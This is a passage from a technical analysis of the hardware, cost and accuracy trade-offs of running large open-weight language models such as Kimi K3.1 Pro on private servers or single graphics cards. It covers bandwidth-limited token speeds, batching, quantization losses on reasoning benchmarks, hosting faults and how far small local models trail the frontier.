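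The real limit is probably lower, because K3 uses its 16-bit parts for every token. For each token, the model activates 16 of the 896 experts in a layer. If 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters are active, about 55 billion are outside the experts and about 49 billion are in the chosen experts. The parameters outside the experts take 110 gigabytes at 16 bits, and those in the chosen experts take 26 gigabytes at 4.25 bits. With this split, the whole file would be 1,568 gigabytes, within half a percent of the size Hyperstack measured, so the split is probably about right.

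On that estimate, each token requires reading 136 gigabytes instead of 52. Memory that reads 800 gigabytes a second then allows about 6 tokens a second. One trace takes almost two and a half hours, and 16 run one after another take about 38 hours. NVIDIA's version of K3 stores much of the attention at 8 bits, which could raise the limit to about 10 tokens a second.

Small systems can come close to the speed limit set by their memory. *Integer-Exact Microscaling* (2026) tested faster arithmetic for 4-bit models on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a mixture-of-experts model with 125 billion parameters. For a single request, the speed stayed within 3% of that of Apple's existing software, because the chip was waiting for parameters from memory.

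Large servers run far below the speed their memory bandwidth would allow. Eight B300-class chips can read about 64 terabytes a second from memory, enough for over 400 tokens a second with K3, but the vLLM project measured 111. Doubling the chips to 16, and so the bandwidth, raised the speed only to 118. One user with 16 H200s got 16.8 tokens a second and attributed this to the chips, which cannot calculate in MXFP4 directly and have to convert the numbers as they go.

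Speculative decoding can make a large server much faster without changing the quality of the answers. A small model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them in one pass and keeps those consistent with its own predictions. With a small model trained for K3, vLLM went from 111 to 331 tokens a second on eight chips and from 118 to 370 on 16. The gain is larger when the text is more predictable. K3 accepted about 4.7 tokens per pass in coding and 2.6 in creative writing. A machine short of memory bandwidth would gain less, because each predicted token needs its own experts.

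For comparison, Artificial Analysis measured 77 tokens a second on Moonshot's standard service. Moonshot says its Highspeed version is two to three times faster. So one person using a B300 server alone could get answers faster than most of Moonshot's customers do.

### Many requests at once

A server normally handles many requests together, which is called batching. It reads a parameter from memory once and uses it for every request that needs it. The user with 16 H200s measured how much this helps, with answers of up to 512 tokens:

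| Requests at once | Total tokens per second | Median wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.8 | 28 seconds |
| 8 | 43.9 | about 31 seconds |
| 16 | 76.9 | about 43 seconds |
| 32 | 84.4 | 57 seconds |
| 54 | 146.9 | 60 seconds |

With 54 simultaneous requests, the system generated nearly nine times as many tokens per second as with one, and each user waited about twice as long. Throughput was still rising at 54 requests.

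Mixture-of-experts models benefit less from batching than other models, because requests choose different experts. Suppose 16 attempts at a problem run together and choose their experts independently. In each layer they use about

896 × (1 − (1 − 16/896)¹⁶) ≈ 224 experts,

a quarter of the total. By the estimates above, the processor reads 110 gigabytes of shared parameters once and about 365 gigabytes of experts, to write 16 tokens. That is 30 gigabytes per token instead of 136. At 800 gigabytes a second, all 16 attempts could finish in a little over eight hours, compared with 38 in sequence. This is still a best case, but it makes repeated attempts on modest hardware an overnight job.

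The cache limits how many traces can run at once. Sixteen traces of 50,000 tokens need room for 800,000 tokens, but the H200 system had room for only 308,608, or about six long traces. Interpolating from the table suggests that six requests would together produce about 37 tokens a second, so 16 long attempts would take about six hours. With a larger cache, the system could run all 16 together in about three hours.

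### Offloading to system memory or disk

If the graphics cards are too small for the model, the software can leave part of it in the computer's main memory, which is cheaper and slower. This is called offloading. The time per token is then the sum of two parts:

time = (bytes read from fast memory ÷ fast bandwidth) + (bytes read from slow memory ÷ slow bandwidth).

Reading from the slower memory usually takes most of the time, so it matters which parameters are stored there. The experts are the best choice because each token uses only a few of them. K3.1 Pro reads 136 gigabytes per token. If the whole model is in main memory that delivers 500 gigabytes a second, the limit is under 4 tokens a second. The 110 gigabytes that every token uses can instead go on four 32-gigabyte cards that read 1,800 gigabytes a second. The cards then take 0.06 seconds per token and the main memory 0.05, which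 raises the limit to almost 9 tokens a second. The owner still needs about 1.5 terabytes of main memory, but only four cards instead of 49.

Some newer models have designs that work well with slow memory. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has a lookup table with 51 billion parameters and fetches only the entries it needs. A table like that can be kept in slow memory without slowing the model much.

Disks are slower still. A fast solid-state drive reads roughly 10 gigabytes a second, so fetching 26 gigabytes of experts takes 2.6 seconds per token, and a 50,000-token trace takes a day and a half. The actual time would be shorter, because consecutive tokens often reuse experts and software can keep the most frequently used ones in memory. Even so, disk offloading is useful for little beyond trying a model out.

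### Links between machines

One way to split a model across several machines is to give each machine some of the layers and have it pass its result to the next. Little data crosses the network, so ordinary cables are good enough. But the machines work on a request in turn, so a single user gets no more speed than one machine would give. While one machine works, the others sit idle unless they have other requests to process.

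In the second arrangement, every machine holds a slice of every layer and they all work on the same token. This combines their bandwidth, but the machines have to exchange results in each layer before any of them can continue. When vLLM ran K3 at 111 tokens a second, each of the model's 93 attention layers took about 97 microseconds, including the exchange. A single message on an ordinary office network can take that long. This is why large servers connect their accelerators with special high-speed links, and why vLLM's gain from 8 chips to 16 was small.

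Hyperstack reports that Moonshot recommends 64 or more closely linked accelerators for K3. This advice is for companies with many users. Spreading the model's experts over a large group of chips lets each chip serve many requests at once but slows individual answers.

At the other extreme, some people have linked desktop computers. Willison (2026) noted in January that two Mac Studios with 512 gigabytes of memory each, at $10,000 apiece, had run Moonshot's earlier trillion-parameter models. K3.1 Pro would need four of these machines. One forum user suggested 16 linked DGX Sparks, Nvidia's small desktop machines, as the cheapest way to run K3. Each one's memory delivers about 273 gigabytes a second, so if the machines split the model by layers, one user would get at most about 2 tokens a second.

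### Which models fit which machines

The table lists the memory that the leading open models need for their parameters alone. The sizes for DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3 are estimates based on 4.25 bits per parameter.

| Model | Parameters | Size | Hardware that can hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | about 1,560 GB | one server with 8 B300s, or two servers with 8 B200s or H200s each |
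| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | about 850 GB | one server with 8 H200s |
| Amazon Ergo | 1.1 trillion | 626 GB | one server with 8 H200s |
| Kimi K2.6 | about 1 trillion | 555 GB | one server with 8 H100s |
| GLM-5.3 | about 750 billion | about 400 GB | one server with 8 H100s |
| Gemma 4 26B | 26 billion | about 14 GB | one 16 GB graphics card |

The GLM-5.3 row assumes that it is the same size as the 750-billion-parameter model on which Z.ai built GLM-5.4.

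Every model in the table except Gemma, a small Google model, is too big for a normal workstation. GMI Cloud, which rents out GPUs, says Gemma generates 85 tokens a second on consumer hardware. Gemma activates only 4 billion parameters per token.

A model that only just fits in memory is often impractical to run, because the cache needs space too. Ergo would barely fit in the 640 gigabytes of eight H100s, leaving almost no memory for conversations. Four H200s have 564 gigabytes, slightly more than Kimi K2.6 needs, but *Kimi K2.6 REAM-25%* reports that the model could not run there with a usable cache. It describes merging some of the model's experts to shrink it to 422 gigabytes, and recommends the original for anyone with a bigger server.

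Ergo should be the easier of the two leading models to run yourself, since it is 40% of the size of K3.1 Pro and has about half as many active parameters. But Amazon designed Ergo to run well on the company's own chips. TechCrunch, as quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026), found it unclear how easily customers would get it running elsewhere, although it works with vLLM and SGLang, a similar program. Amazon advertises speeds of over 400 tokens a second, and 2,200 in a preview on a specialised chip (Millward, 2026, *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*). Those speeds are for its own service, so owners of Nvidia servers shouldn't expect to match them.

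K3.1 Pro also runs on Huawei's Atlas A3 and Ascend 950 systems, TechNode reports, which gives Chinese owners an alternative to Nvidia.

### Cost per million tokens

A server costs about the same whether or not anyone is using it, so the cost of a token depends on how many the owner needs:

cost per million tokens = cost per hour ÷ millions of tokens used per hour.

Suppose a server with eight B300s costs $500,000 and lasts four years, which comes to $14.30 an hour. It draws about 14 kilowatts, so electricity, including cooling, costs about $2 an hour at 12 cents per kilowatt-hour. If installing updates and fixing faults takes a quarter of the time of an engineer who costs $200,000 a year, that adds $5.70 an hour. The total is about $22 an hour, or $193,000 a year, though prices vary a lot between buyers and countries. The speeds below are vLLM's measurements for K3 on eight chips.

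| How the owner uses the server | Millions of tokens per hour | Cost per million |
|---|---|---|
| One request at a time, day and night | 0.40 | $55 |
| The same, with speculative decoding | 1.19 | $18 |
| The same, but only 40 hours a week | 0.28 on average | $78 |
| Batched, at 611 tokens a second, day and night | 2.20 | $10 |

Moonshot charges $10 per million output tokens for K3.1 Pro, so the last row is the break-even point. One researcher with a private server can't reach it, because it takes enough users or parallel attempts to keep the server generating 611 tokens a second without a pause.

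Cloud companies have a large advantage in cost per token. vLLM reports that a rack of 72 chips can handle over 2,000 tokens per second per chip with K3. At the example's price of $2.75 per chip per hour, a million tokens would cost about 38 cents. That throughput figure may include tokens the model reads as well as those it writes, so output probably costs more, but the cost could easily be several times lower than what a small owner pays.

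Hosted customers also pay $2 per million input tokens, or 20 cents per million for text already in Moonshot's cache. In agent work, the cost of resending the history adds up. Amazon found that K3.1 Pro cost $1.58 and took 21.7 minutes on average for each task in its private software engineering test. At that price, $193,000 buys about 122,000 tasks a year. To break even, an owner would have to run 14 tasks an hour around the clock, which means about five at a time if the local server were as fast as the hosted one. If the staff only use it for 40 hours a week, they need 21 agents running all day. A large engineering group could do that, but a small laboratory probably couldn't.

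The break-even can be very different for research problems. A 50,000-token trace costs 50 cents on Moonshot's service, so 16 attempts cost $8, plus a little for input. The server's annual cost would pay for 16 attempts at each of about 24,000 problems, which is more hard problems than most groups have.

Cheaper hardware doesn't necessarily lower the cost per token. Four Mac Studios at $10,000 each cost about $1.30 an hour, including electricity, if the purchase price is spread over four years. At 6 tokens a second, they generate only 21,000 tokens an hour, which works out to about $60 per million. Batching could in theory bring that close to the hosted price. But the initial outlay is $40,000 instead of half a million, which may matter more than the cost per token to someone who runs a few problems a week.

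Renting a server by the hour avoids paying for idle time, but setup causes delays. K3.1 Pro's files take about three and a half hours to download at a gigabit per second, and K3 took 13 minutes to start on the H200 system and about 18 on NVIDIA's B300 server. The server's owner could also, in principle, see the data.

### Cheaper models on both sides

Lower hosted prices make it harder for a private server to compete. Ergo costs $3 per million output tokens on Amazon's service, according to TrustList. A server that cost $22 an hour would have to generate over 2,000 tokens a second around the clock to match that. *Amazon's Ergo puts a price on keeping AI data in house* (Gupta, 2026) concludes that Ergo costs more to run privately, and that businesses accept this to keep their data in house. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is cheaper still. *Kimi最大迷思是，它什么都想要，但卡是有限的* (Huxiu, 2026) puts the price of a million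 input tokens plus a million output tokens at 75 cents off-peak and $1.50 at peak times, compared with $12 for K3.1 Pro.

Among closed models, Claude Opus 5.5 costs twice as much as K3.1 Pro, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol costs the same as K3.1 Pro, according to Willison. Opus 5.5 costs $20 per million output tokens, so the example server breaks even against it at about 306 tokens a second, compared with 611 against K3.1 Pro.

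That comparison assumes the two models are equally good. On hard tasks, a better comparison is the cost per success, which is the cost of an attempt divided by the chance that it works. On Terminal-Bench-Science, Opus 5.5 solved about 1.7 times as many tasks as K3.1 Pro, by Moonshot's figures. If both use the same number of tokens, Opus costs twice as much per attempt but only about 20% more per solved task. On ProgramBench, where Opus scored just over twice as high as K3.1 Pro, it is about 3% cheaper per solved task. Finding the failed attempts also takes someone's time.

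Closed models have become more competitive on price. Village's *Closed AI models now dominate the price-performance frontier* (2026) estimated the most capable model at each of 201 budgets per task. Open models led at 41% of those budgets in June 2026 but at only 3% by the end of October, nearly all of them at the very cheapest end. Village attributes most of the change to two small OpenAI models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra. The estimates use hosted prices, and Village notes that open models can be cheaper on private hardware. That is true for owners who keep their hardware busy or already have it for something else. For most people with hard problems and a normal workload, buying a server to save money on tokens is a bad investment.

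### Licence terms

An open-weight licence can affect a model's price as well as what its owner may do with it. Moonshot released its K2 models under a slightly modified version of the permissive MIT licence, which required commercial products with over 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name. The K3 licence is stricter and drops the MIT label, as Willison (2026) pointed out when the weights came out in July. A company with revenue over $20 million a year needs a separate agreement with Moonshot to sell access to the model as a service. Interconnected calls that threshold "comically low", since almost every cloud platform exceeds it.

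A university or an engineering firm can still run K3 for its own staff under this rule, but Moonshot gets a say in who can host the model, which weakens competition on price. Higher hosted prices would make running a private server more worthwhile, so the licence may help some owners break even.

A company that plans to build a product on K3.1 Pro or Ergo should read that model's licence first, especially if customers will use the model directly.

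### When privacy decides

Some users cannot send their data to a hosted model, even if it would be cheaper or faster. A defence contractor may be legally barred from sending designs to an outside service, and a hospital may have promised patients that their records will stay on its own computers. Their alternative to a local model is often no model, so they need to know whether one they can afford to run is good enough to be worth having.

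Whether a private server is necessary may depend on exactly what the rule forbids. If the rule is meant to avoid services run from China, an American company hosting the same weights may be acceptable. If it is meant to stop providers from keeping data, Amazon offers Ergo with zero data retention, according to TrustList. Both options cost far less than a private server, but they depend on the provider keeping its word.

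If the data can't leave the building, the budget limits the choice of model. A server with eight B300s can run the best open model in the form its developer intended. An organisation with a $10,000 workstation has to use a much smaller model or a compressed copy of a larger one.

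## What is lost when the model is shrunk to fit

Someone whose machine is too small for a model can store the parameters with fewer bits (quantization) or switch to a model with fewer parameters. People with a single graphics card often do both. Each choice reduces accuracy somewhat, and the reduction is larger on hard problems than on easy ones.

### Rounding to sixteen levels

A 16-bit number can take about 65,000 different values, while a 4-bit number can take only 16. To make the most of those 16, rounding software splits the parameters into small groups, often of 128, and stores a scale s for each group. It then replaces each parameter x with a small whole number q:

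q = round(x ÷ s), and the recovered value is s × q.

If the largest parameter by absolute value in a group of five is −0.91, and the software uses the whole numbers from −7 to 7, the scale is 0.91 ÷ 7 = 0.13. At 2 bits, the software might use only −1, 0 and 1, with a scale of 0.91.

| Original | Stored at 4 bits | Recovered | Stored at 2 bits | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 5 | 0.65 | 1 | 0.91 |
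| −0.35 | −3 | −0.39 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.08 | 1 | 0.13 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.91 | −7 | −0.91 | −1 | −0.91 |
| 0.27 | 2 | 0.26 | 0 | 0 |

At 4 bits, no value moves by more than 0.05, but at 2 bits, three of the five become zero. The rounding error can be as large as half the scale, which is under 0.004 at 8 bits, 0.065 at 4 bits and 0.455 at 2 bits. The outlier, −0.91, sets the scale for its whole group and so makes the rounding coarser for every other value in it. Smaller groups limit how many values an outlier affects.

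### Rounding after training or during it

Most rounded models come from post-training quantization, which rounds a finished model without training it further. The simplest method rounds each parameter to the nearest level. Better methods first run some sample text through the model. GPTQ, for example, goes through the layers and picks roundings that change each layer's output as little as possible, while AWQ protects the parameters that affect the output most.

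The method used to shrink a model matters a lot. In *Quantization Inflates Reasoning*, Lian, Krichene and colleagues (2026) tested Alibaba's 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B on the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME. The model solved 77% at 16 bits. At 4 bits it solved 50% with simple rounding, 73% with GPTQ and 80% with AWQ. The GPTQ and AWQ results each differ from the 16-bit result by one problem.

The choice of sample text matters too. When Lian and colleagues used GPTQ to round the same model to 3 bits, it averaged 28% across their tests if the sample text came from Wikipedia, and 65% if it came from the model's own reasoning about mathematics. Someone who downloads a rounded copy usually can't tell which kind of text its maker used.

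Quantization-aware training simulates the rounding while training continues, so the parameters adapt to it. At 3 bits, this brought Qwen3-4B's average to 68%, compared with 73% for the 16-bit original. It requires training hardware and suitable data, so developers mostly do it. Moonshot did it for Kimi K3, and its earlier Kimi K2 Thinking was also released at 4 bits, according to Pandaily's *Kimi K2 Thinking Ranks No. 2 Globally, No. 1 Among Open-Source Models*. Running such a model as released therefore adds no rounding loss.

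### Hard tests at 8, 4, 3 and 2 bits

The table shows some of Lian and colleagues' results after post-training quantization. Qwen3-30B is a mixture-of-experts model, and HQQ is a rounding method that uses no sample text. The last column averages six reasoning tests. The memory figures are calculated from the number of parameters.

| Model | Bits and method | Memory | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond | Average |
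|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 16 | 60 GB | 87% | 71% | 75% |
| Qwen3-30B | 4, GPTQ | 15 GB | 87% | 74% | 75% |
| Qwen3-30B | 3, GPTQ | 11 GB | 83% | 74% | 75% |
| Qwen3-30B | 3, HQQ | 11 GB | 63% | 66% | 64% |
| Qwen3-4B | 16 | 8 GB | 77% | 70% | 73% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4, GPTQ | 2 GB | 73% | 68% | 72% |
| Qwen3-4B | 3, GPTQ | 1.5 GB | 63% | 52% | 67% |

When quantized to 4 bits with a good method, neither model had a measurable loss on the tests. At 3 bits, the larger model held up if the method was good, but the smaller one lost 18 points on graduate science.

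Differences of a few points in these results mean little. Lian and colleagues ran each test once, using 30 questions for AIME and 100 for each of the others. Microsoft's Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, scored 55% on GPQA at 16 bits and between 61% and 69% at 4 bits. Rounding can't add scientific knowledge, so chance alone can apparently move a score by around ten points.

*Evaluating the Safety and Skill Reasoning of Large Reasoning Models* (2025), an older study, reached a much more pessimistic conclusion about 4 bits. It rounded a small reasoning model with GPTQ and tested it on AIME, GPQA and LSAT questions. The 4-bit version did significantly worse on all three, so the rest of the study used only 8 bits, which made generation about 1.6 times as fast. The models in its speed tests had 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, and rounding harms small models more. Unsuitable sample text for GPTQ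 could also explain the result. For a model of a few billion parameters, 8 bits is safer and the extra memory is trivial.

Quantization lowers scores on agent tasks a little more than on exams. On a test of tool use over several turns, Qwen3-30B fell from 55.9% to 54.1% at 4 bits and 47.3% at 3 bits. Qwen3-4B fell from 52.1% to 50.9% at 4 bits and 31.4% at 3 bits.

At 2 bits the losses are clear even in a larger model. *Beyond 4 bits* (2026) compared 4-bit and 2-bit versions of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 40 of the harder problems from MATH, a set of competition-style questions. The 4-bit version solved 26 and the 2-bit version solved 20. The 2-bit version hit the answer-length limit 16 times, compared with 10 for the 4-bit version, so overlong answers may account for the whole difference. The 2-bit version also didn't save any memory, because its method kept a separate table of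 values for every expert, which brought the total to 7.23 bits per parameter.

### Whether small errors build up

Each token a model writes becomes part of the text it reads next, so a small early error can push the rest of the reasoning off course. If that happens often, rounding should do more harm on tasks with long traces. The results in *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) mostly fit this. At 3 bits, one model's score fell from 91.1% to 90.1% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and from 45.6% to 30.0% on AIME. The 16-bit model wrote about 1,900 tokens per problem on GSM8K and 12,700 on AIME.

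Length can't be the only cause, though. If rounding added a small fixed chance of a fatal error at every token, that chance would have to be about one in 30,000 to explain the AIME result. The same rate would cut the GSM8K score to about 86% and the MATH score from 93% to 82%, but the actual scores were 90% and 91%. The model probably recovers from most slips on easy problems and from fewer on hard ones.

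Training results also suggest that errors accumulate. In ordinary quantization-aware training, the model learns from fixed example solutions and never has to continue from its own mistakes. *Right On Q* (2026) instead trains the rounded model on its own traces. In five of six settings, the gain over the best other method was largest on AIME or competitive programming, the tests with the longest answers. With this training, a 2-bit Qwen3-4B averaged higher on nine benchmarks than the twice-as-large Qwen3-8B did when reduced to 2 bits by any of the other methods.

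There is little sign that errors from 4-bit quantization accumulate over long outputs. Qwen3-30B wrote about 18,000 tokens per AIME problem and solved as many problems at 4 bits with GPTQ as it did at 16 bits.

Rounded models write more, even when they get the right answer. Lian and colleagues found that Qwen3-30B's traces were 4% longer at 4 bits with GPTQ and 19% longer at 3 bits. With HQQ, Qwen3-4B's traces were 6% longer at 4 bits and almost four times as long at 3 bits. The extra text was largely repetition, such as checking the same step again. Asking the 4-bit Qwen3-4B not to restate things shortened its traces by 30% on a coding test but cut its score from 90% to 81%.

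Longer traces can cancel the speed gained from rounding. On one test, Qwen3-4B took 292 seconds at 4 bits and 285 at 16, although it wrote each token faster at 4 bits. This matters less on a home computer, where memory bandwidth usually limits speed, because a 4-bit model can write up to four times as fast as a 16-bit one there and 6% more text makes little difference. But for Qwen3-4B, 3-bit HQQ would be about 2.8 times slower than 4-bit HQQ, because the longer traces add far more time than using one less bit saves.

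### What one graphics card can run

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that one gaming card could run models matching the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. In the data behind that estimate, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B came out six months after o3-mini, the first closed model to score as high on the Intelligence Index. Epoch AI's list of its work on open models included no update to the estimate as of late October 2026, so the current figure has to come from other data.

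By April 2026, small models had matched GPT-5, then eight months old, on the version of the Intelligence Index in use at the time. According to Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026), Qwen3.5-27B scored 42, the same as GPT-5 at medium effort, and Google's Gemma 4 31B scored 39, the same as GPT-5 at low effort. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from August 2025, scored about 24. On GPQA Diamond, Qwen3.5-27B scored 86%, compared with 74% for the best model that ran on one graphics card nine months earlier.

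Those small models beat GPT-5 at some things but were much worse at remembering facts, and longer reasoning doesn't bring back a fact that a model never stored. Gemma 4 31B beat GPT-5 at low effort on Humanity's Last Exam, 23% to 18%. But on AA-Omniscience, a factual knowledge test that gives negative scores to models that make too much up, Qwen3.5-27B scored −42 and Gemma −45, while GPT-5 scored −10. Qwen3.5's largest version, with 397 billion parameters, scored −30.

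The Epoch Capabilities Index gives a broader comparison, with error bars. These are scores from Epoch AI's May 2026 data:

| Model | Access | Parameters | ECI score | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro | closed | not public | 159.4 | 155.8 to 167.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | open | about 1 trillion | 151.6 | 148.4 to 159.3 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, hosted by Alibaba | open | 35 billion | 144.9 | 141.0 to 151.4 |
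| gpt-oss-120b | open | about 120 billion | 140.8 | 135.3 to 148.0 |

Gemma 4 31B had no score, presumably because it had too few results. At 4 bits, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B fits easily on one gaming card, while gpt-oss-120b needs about 64 gigabytes of memory, so it requires a large workstation card or a computer with a lot of shared memory.

Alibaba released the Qwen model in February 2026, about ten months after OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, the first closed model that clearly scored higher. However, the interval around the Qwen model's score is wide. At the lower end, the first closed model ahead would be o1, which is 14 months older than the Qwen model. At the upper end, it would be Gemini 3 Pro, which is only three months older. The true uncertainty is probably smaller than that, because the closed models have similarly lopsided intervals and some of the error must be common to all of them.

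In August 2026 small models seemed to have almost caught up with large ones. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, called the model "truly astonishing". It was one point behind GLM-5.2 and an updated DeepSeek V4 Pro, which have 753 billion and 1.7 trillion parameters. Claude Opus 5 scored 63 on that version of the index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5 vs Qwen3.5 35B A3B*, so the closed leader was at least 11 points ahead. Mozilla's September comparison put the best single-GPU model 23 points behind the leader, but it apparently left out Qwen3.8-27B and so overstated the gap for owners of one card on those tests.

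The results were different on the harder October tests. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B* gives the same model a score of 20, compared with 58 for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort. Qwen3.8-27B scored 18 and 16 at lower effort settings, and 10 without a reasoning trace. The October index is closer to the problems that matter here because it includes research physics, scientific work in a terminal and contributions to real software projects. In Liu and Han's coding tests, Qwen3.8-27B similarly passed about half as many of the hardest tasks as Opus 5.5.

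Alibaba released Qwen4-35B-A3B on December 4, 2026, and TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) describes it as a model for local deployment. It scores 25 on the same index, the highest of any model with under 150 billion parameters, according to *35B！阿里Qwen4开源首发* (2026) from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西. OpenAI's small closed model GPT-6 Luna scores 28. Only 3 billion of Qwen4-35B-A3B's parameters are active for each token, so it reads about a ninth as much memory per token as Qwen3.8-27B.

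智东西 reports that Qwen4-35B-A3B runs in 18 gigabytes, or about 4 bits per parameter. The score of 25 probably belongs to the 16-bit version, which takes 70 gigabytes. Based on the evidence above, the difference in score between the two versions should be small, but nobody had had time to measure it by December 5.

### A fixed amount of memory

An owner with a fixed amount of memory can often choose between a large model at few bits and a smaller one at full precision. Lian and colleagues' results favour the larger model down to 4 bits. Qwen3-30B at 4 bits takes 15 gigabytes and solved 26 of the 30 AIME problems with GPTQ. At 16 bits, Qwen3-4B solved 23 and Phi-4, which takes 28 gigabytes, solved 22. At 3 bits the result depends on the quantization method. With GPTQ, Qwen3-30B still beat Qwen3-4B, but with HQQ it solved only 19 problems.

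The gain from size depends on the models. In April, Qwen3.5-27B had the same index score as the Qwen3.5 model with 122 billion parameters. On a machine with 64 gigabytes of memory, the smaller model fits at 16 bits and the larger one at 4, so the choice depends on speed. The 27-billion model uses all its parameters for every token and reads 54 gigabytes each time, while the 122-billion model uses only 10 billion and reads about 5 gigabytes. The larger model could therefore run about ten times as fast. On a machine with 16 gigabytes, only the 27-billion model fits, at 4 bits.

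A newer model is often a better use of memory than a bigger one. In late July 2026, Thinking Machines released Inkling Small, which has 276 billion parameters. It scored 40, within a point of Inkling, a model more than three times its size, according to Artificial Analysis' *Inkling Small lands within a point of Inkling* (2026). Less than three weeks later, Qwen3.8-27B scored 52 with about a tenth of Inkling Small's parameters.

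The best open models are harder to shrink. Kimi K3.1 Pro is already a 4-bit model, and fitting it into a 512-gigabyte desktop computer would take fewer than 1.5 bits per parameter, even with no memory set aside for the conversation. GLM-5.3 fits there at about 4 bits, but it scored 8% on Terminal-Bench-Science against K3.1 Pro's 38%, so a badly degraded K3.1 Pro might still be the better choice for scientific computing. The studies above don't answer this question because they only tested models of up to 30 billion parameters. Larger models tolerated rounding better within that range, which gives some hope for trillion-parameter models, but the easy reductions have already been made in K3.1 Pro.

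### Faults in the software that runs a model

Incorrect setup can also make a model less accurate. Chat models need their input in an exact format, with special markers that show where a user's message begins and where the reasoning ends. Code called the chat template adds these markers. If the software uses the wrong template, the model receives text unlike any in its training data, and its answers may get worse without any error message. A test score can fall just as much if the scoring software looks for the answer in the wrong format.

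In Lian and colleagues' tables, Phi-4 scored 0% on a programming test at 16 bits, which they attribute to mismatches between its output and their test software. Phi-4 also solved 73% of the AIME problems but only 44% of GSM8K's school word problems. Since the AIME problems are harder, a format problem may have lowered the GSM8K score too.

Length limits do similar damage. Qwen3-30B's AIME traces averaged more than 18,000 tokens, so a program that stops output at 16,384 tokens would cut many of them off before the final answer. Default settings for randomness matter too. *Temperature* controls how often the model picks a less likely token, and *top-p* rules out the least likely ones.

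Both individuals and hosting companies make these mistakes. After Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking, users reported strange benchmark scores. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes a large share of the cases to wrong temperature and top-p settings. Moonshot then locked temperature at 1.0 and top-p at 0.95 on its own service, and started checking that users' software sent the model's earlier reasoning back to it. But it still saw a large difference between its own service and another company's on one benchmark, and when it tested more hosts, it found that such differences were widespread.

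### Moonshot's Vendor Verifier

Moonshot's first response was the K2 Vendor Verifier, a test of tool calls. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* explains that the test sends a host a fixed set of conversations, then checks whether the model calls tools in the same cases as on Moonshot's own service and whether the calls have the right format. In the November 2025 results in Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier*, K2 Thinking called tools 1,958 times on Moonshot's standard service, 1,984 times on its faster one and 1,703 times at the hosting company Fireworks. All the calls had a valid format. The two Moonshot services differed by about 1%, so Fireworks' 13% shortfall looks like a real difference in behaviour. A user would have noticed only that the model seemed to use its tools less often.

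The current version, the Kimi Vendor Verifier, came out with Kimi K2.6 in April 2026 and has six parts:

1. a check that the host enforces the right settings, which it must pass before the other tests
2. OCRBench, a five-minute test of reading text in images
3. MMMU Pro, a test of varied image input
4. AIME 2025, which forces long answers and so exposes faults in the cache and damage from rounding that short tests hide
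5. the tool-call test
6. SWE-Bench, a full coding test, which Moonshot has not released because it depends on a special test environment

The whole set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight Nvidia H20 accelerators each, and the owner of a private cluster could run most of it on their own installation. On AIME 2025, with a limit of 98,304 tokens per answer, Moonshot's service averages 98.4% over 32 runs, or about 15 wrong answers out of 960. A local copy that scored 96% would get about 38 wrong, too many to be explained by chance. A fault that affected only answers to harder problems could still go unnoticed, because AIME is now too easy for these models.

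Moonshot sells the service it uses as the standard, so it benefits when other hosts look bad. However, Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* cites an outside test by Andon Labs, which found the official service much better at tool calls. Moonshot also helps its competitors by giving hosts early access to new models and working with the developers of vLLM and similar programs to fix faults.

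Such faults can make open models look further behind than they are, because testers often run open models on other companies' servers. Epoch AI's data, for example, includes runs of Kimi K2.5 on Fireworks and GLM-4.7 on Together. Small faults also add up in long tasks. If a host corrupts one tool call in 100, about 40% of 50-call jobs could fail, though a real agent can often retry a failed call.

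Faulty hosting can't explain most of the gap. CAISI itself ran DeepSeek V4 Pro from the downloaded weights and still found it 34 points behind GPT-5.5 on PortBench. In Moonshot's own table, K3.1 Pro trails Claude Opus 5.5 by more than 30 points on ProgramBench. Local users lose further performance to hosting faults until someone finds and fixes them.

### Adding up the lags

Someone running models on a personal computer faces two lags, that of open models behind closed ones and that of small open models behind large ones. Measured on a single scale, the two add exactly. In Epoch's May data, the first open model to reach the score of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B was Qwen3-235B, a server-sized model released in July 2025, 100 days after the closed model o3. The smaller Qwen3.5-35B-A3B followed 215 days later, making the total lag 315 days, or about ten months.

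The result is similar when measured in index points. Kimi K2.6 was 7.8 points behind GPT-5.5 Pro in May, and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B was another 6.7 points behind Kimi, so the two gaps were about equal on this index. Together they come to 14.5 points, or about a year at the frontier's average pace of 14 points a year, which Epoch AI measured in September.

On harder tests, hardware accounts for more of the loss. K3.1 Pro was about 12 points behind the leader on the October version of the Intelligence Index. Qwen4-35B-A3B is 33 points behind Opus 5.5's October score, so roughly 21 of those points come from having to use a small model. That share is still smaller than Mozilla's figures implied.

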